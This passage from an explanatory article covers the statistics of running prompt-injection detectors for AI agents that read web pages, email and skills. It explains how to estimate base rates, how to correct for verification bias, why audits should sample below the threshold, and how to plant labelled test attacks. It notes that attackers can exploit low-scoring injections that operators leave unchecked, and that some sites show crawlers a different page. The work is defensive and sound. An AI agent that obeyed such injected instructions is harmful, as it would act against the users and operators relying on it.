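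Unconfirmed alarms are weaker evidence about a source than confirmed ones, particularly when most alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem for computer users who trigger alarms, and calculates how long to wait before acting on an alarm. In its simulations, a simplified version of this waiting policy did better than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

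The raised estimate should eventually expire. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections embedded in HTML elements were gone. Site owners may have removed some of them, but some sites may have shown the researchers' browser a different page, so the operator should check a source again before trusting it.

### Why checking only alarms inflates sensitivity

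Operators tend to review only the inputs that the detector flags. Suppose a million web pages contain 10 attacks, and the detector flags 8 of them. Reviewers who check every alarm find those 8 but miss the other 2. Because every attack they know about raised an alarm, the detector appears to have 100% sensitivity, when the true figure is 80%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs when doctors do a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly on people whose screening test was positive. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the predictive values stay unbiased if the choice of whom to check depends only on the screening result. An operator who checks a random sample of alarms can therefore trust the resulting PPV, but not a sensitivity calculated from the same checks.

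Begg and Greenes developed an early correction, which requires checking some of the negatives too. Let *a* be the alarm rate, *v*₁ the share of checked alarms that are attacks, and *v*₀ the share of checked passed items that are attacks. Scaling each share up to the whole group gives

$$s = \frac{a\,v_1}{a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,v_0}$$

The passed items that reviewers check have to be a random sample. If they check only items that users complained about, *v*₀ will be too high and the detector will seem worse than it is.

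Such random checks are nearly useless where attacks are rare. If an audit of 10,000 passed web pages finds no attacks, the rate of missed attacks could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which is 30 times the web base rate of 1 in 100,000. In a million pages, the detector could have missed 300 attacks in addition to the 8 it caught, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. To show that it catches at least half of the attacks, an audit would have to find no attacks in about 375,000 passed pages. For skills, about 2,500 passed skills with no attacks would be enough to show a sensitivity of at least 95%.

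### Better audits

One remedy is to check more items that score just below the threshold. In the worked example, three quarters of the missed web attacks score between 2.33 and 3.15, but only 0.9% of harmless pages do. Out of a million pages, about 9,100 fall in that range, and checking them all would find 1.5 attacks on average. Checking 10,000 pages chosen at random from all those below the threshold would find 0.02.

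The operator then has to allow for the uneven sampling. If reviewers check half of the pages in that range and 1 in 1,000 of those below it, each attack they find in the range counts as 2 and each one below it counts as 1,000. The statistical package *CompareTests*, available on R-universe, uses this kind of weighting to correct for verification bias. A language model can do most of the checking and leave only the suspicious pages for people.

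The small sample of low-scoring pages is still necessary because new kinds of attack may score far below the threshold. It also makes the checks harder to predict. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) gives the example of a company that investigates only its most valuable systems, which leaves an attacker free to attack moderately valuable ones. Similarly, an agent's operator who never checked low-scoring pages would leave an attacker free to use attacks that score low.

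An operator who planted attacks to measure sensitivity before launch can keep doing so afterwards, so the measurement doesn't depend on real attacks, which are rare. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google simulates attacks on services such as Gmail and Docs. The company runs the same attacks with a defence on and off to measure how much it adds to existing protection.

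Planted attacks measure sensitivity only to the kinds of attack the operator thought to include. Google adds variants of newly discovered attacks to its tests, and an operator can do the same with attacks confirmed in each channel. The test attacks should ask for something harmless, and their records should be labeled as tests. Without the labels, adding 100 test attacks to a million web pages that contain 10 real ones would make the base rate seem 11 times its true value.

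### How often to re-estimate

Small changes in the base rate don't justify a new threshold. If web attacks doubled, keeping the old threshold would raise the total loss by only about 6% compared with resetting it. If they tripled, the extra loss would be about 14%, and if they rose tenfold, about 62%. A reasonable policy is to reset the threshold when the estimated base rate has changed by a factor of three or more, if there are enough confirmed attacks to be fairly sure of the change.

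The following schedule would suit a busy agent service:

| Task | Regular interval | Also do it when |
|---|---|---|
| Compare alarm rates and score distributions with earlier ones | Daily | A new format or tool appears |
| Confirm a random sample of alarms | Weekly | Alarms surge |
| Re-estimate base rates | Weekly for skills, monthly for web pages and email | Reviewers confirm a new campaign |
| Plant test attacks and audit passed items | Monthly | A new kind of attack appears |
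| Measure false-positive rates on fresh harmless samples | Every three months | The detector, a page template or the text formatting changes |

The base rate for skills needs to be estimated more often because one campaign can change it across a marketplace within days. Web injections seem to change more slowly. Of the archived pages that Khodayari and colleagues examined, 93% already had an injection three months before the crawl, and 77% had one six months before.

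The harm from a missed attack can change faster than the base rate, for example when a user gives an agent permission to make payments. The threshold should then change immediately instead of at the next review. Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2019) found that for contamination attacks on water networks, where conditions also vary over time, thresholds adjusted to current conditions did significantly better than fixed ones.

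A new attack can also spread faster than anyone can retrain a detector, so Google keeps simple rules, such as one that removes text matching a known pattern, that it can change through a configuration update. An operator can use a rule like that to stop the exact attack reviewers have just confirmed, then collect variants to retrain the detector and measure a new threshold.
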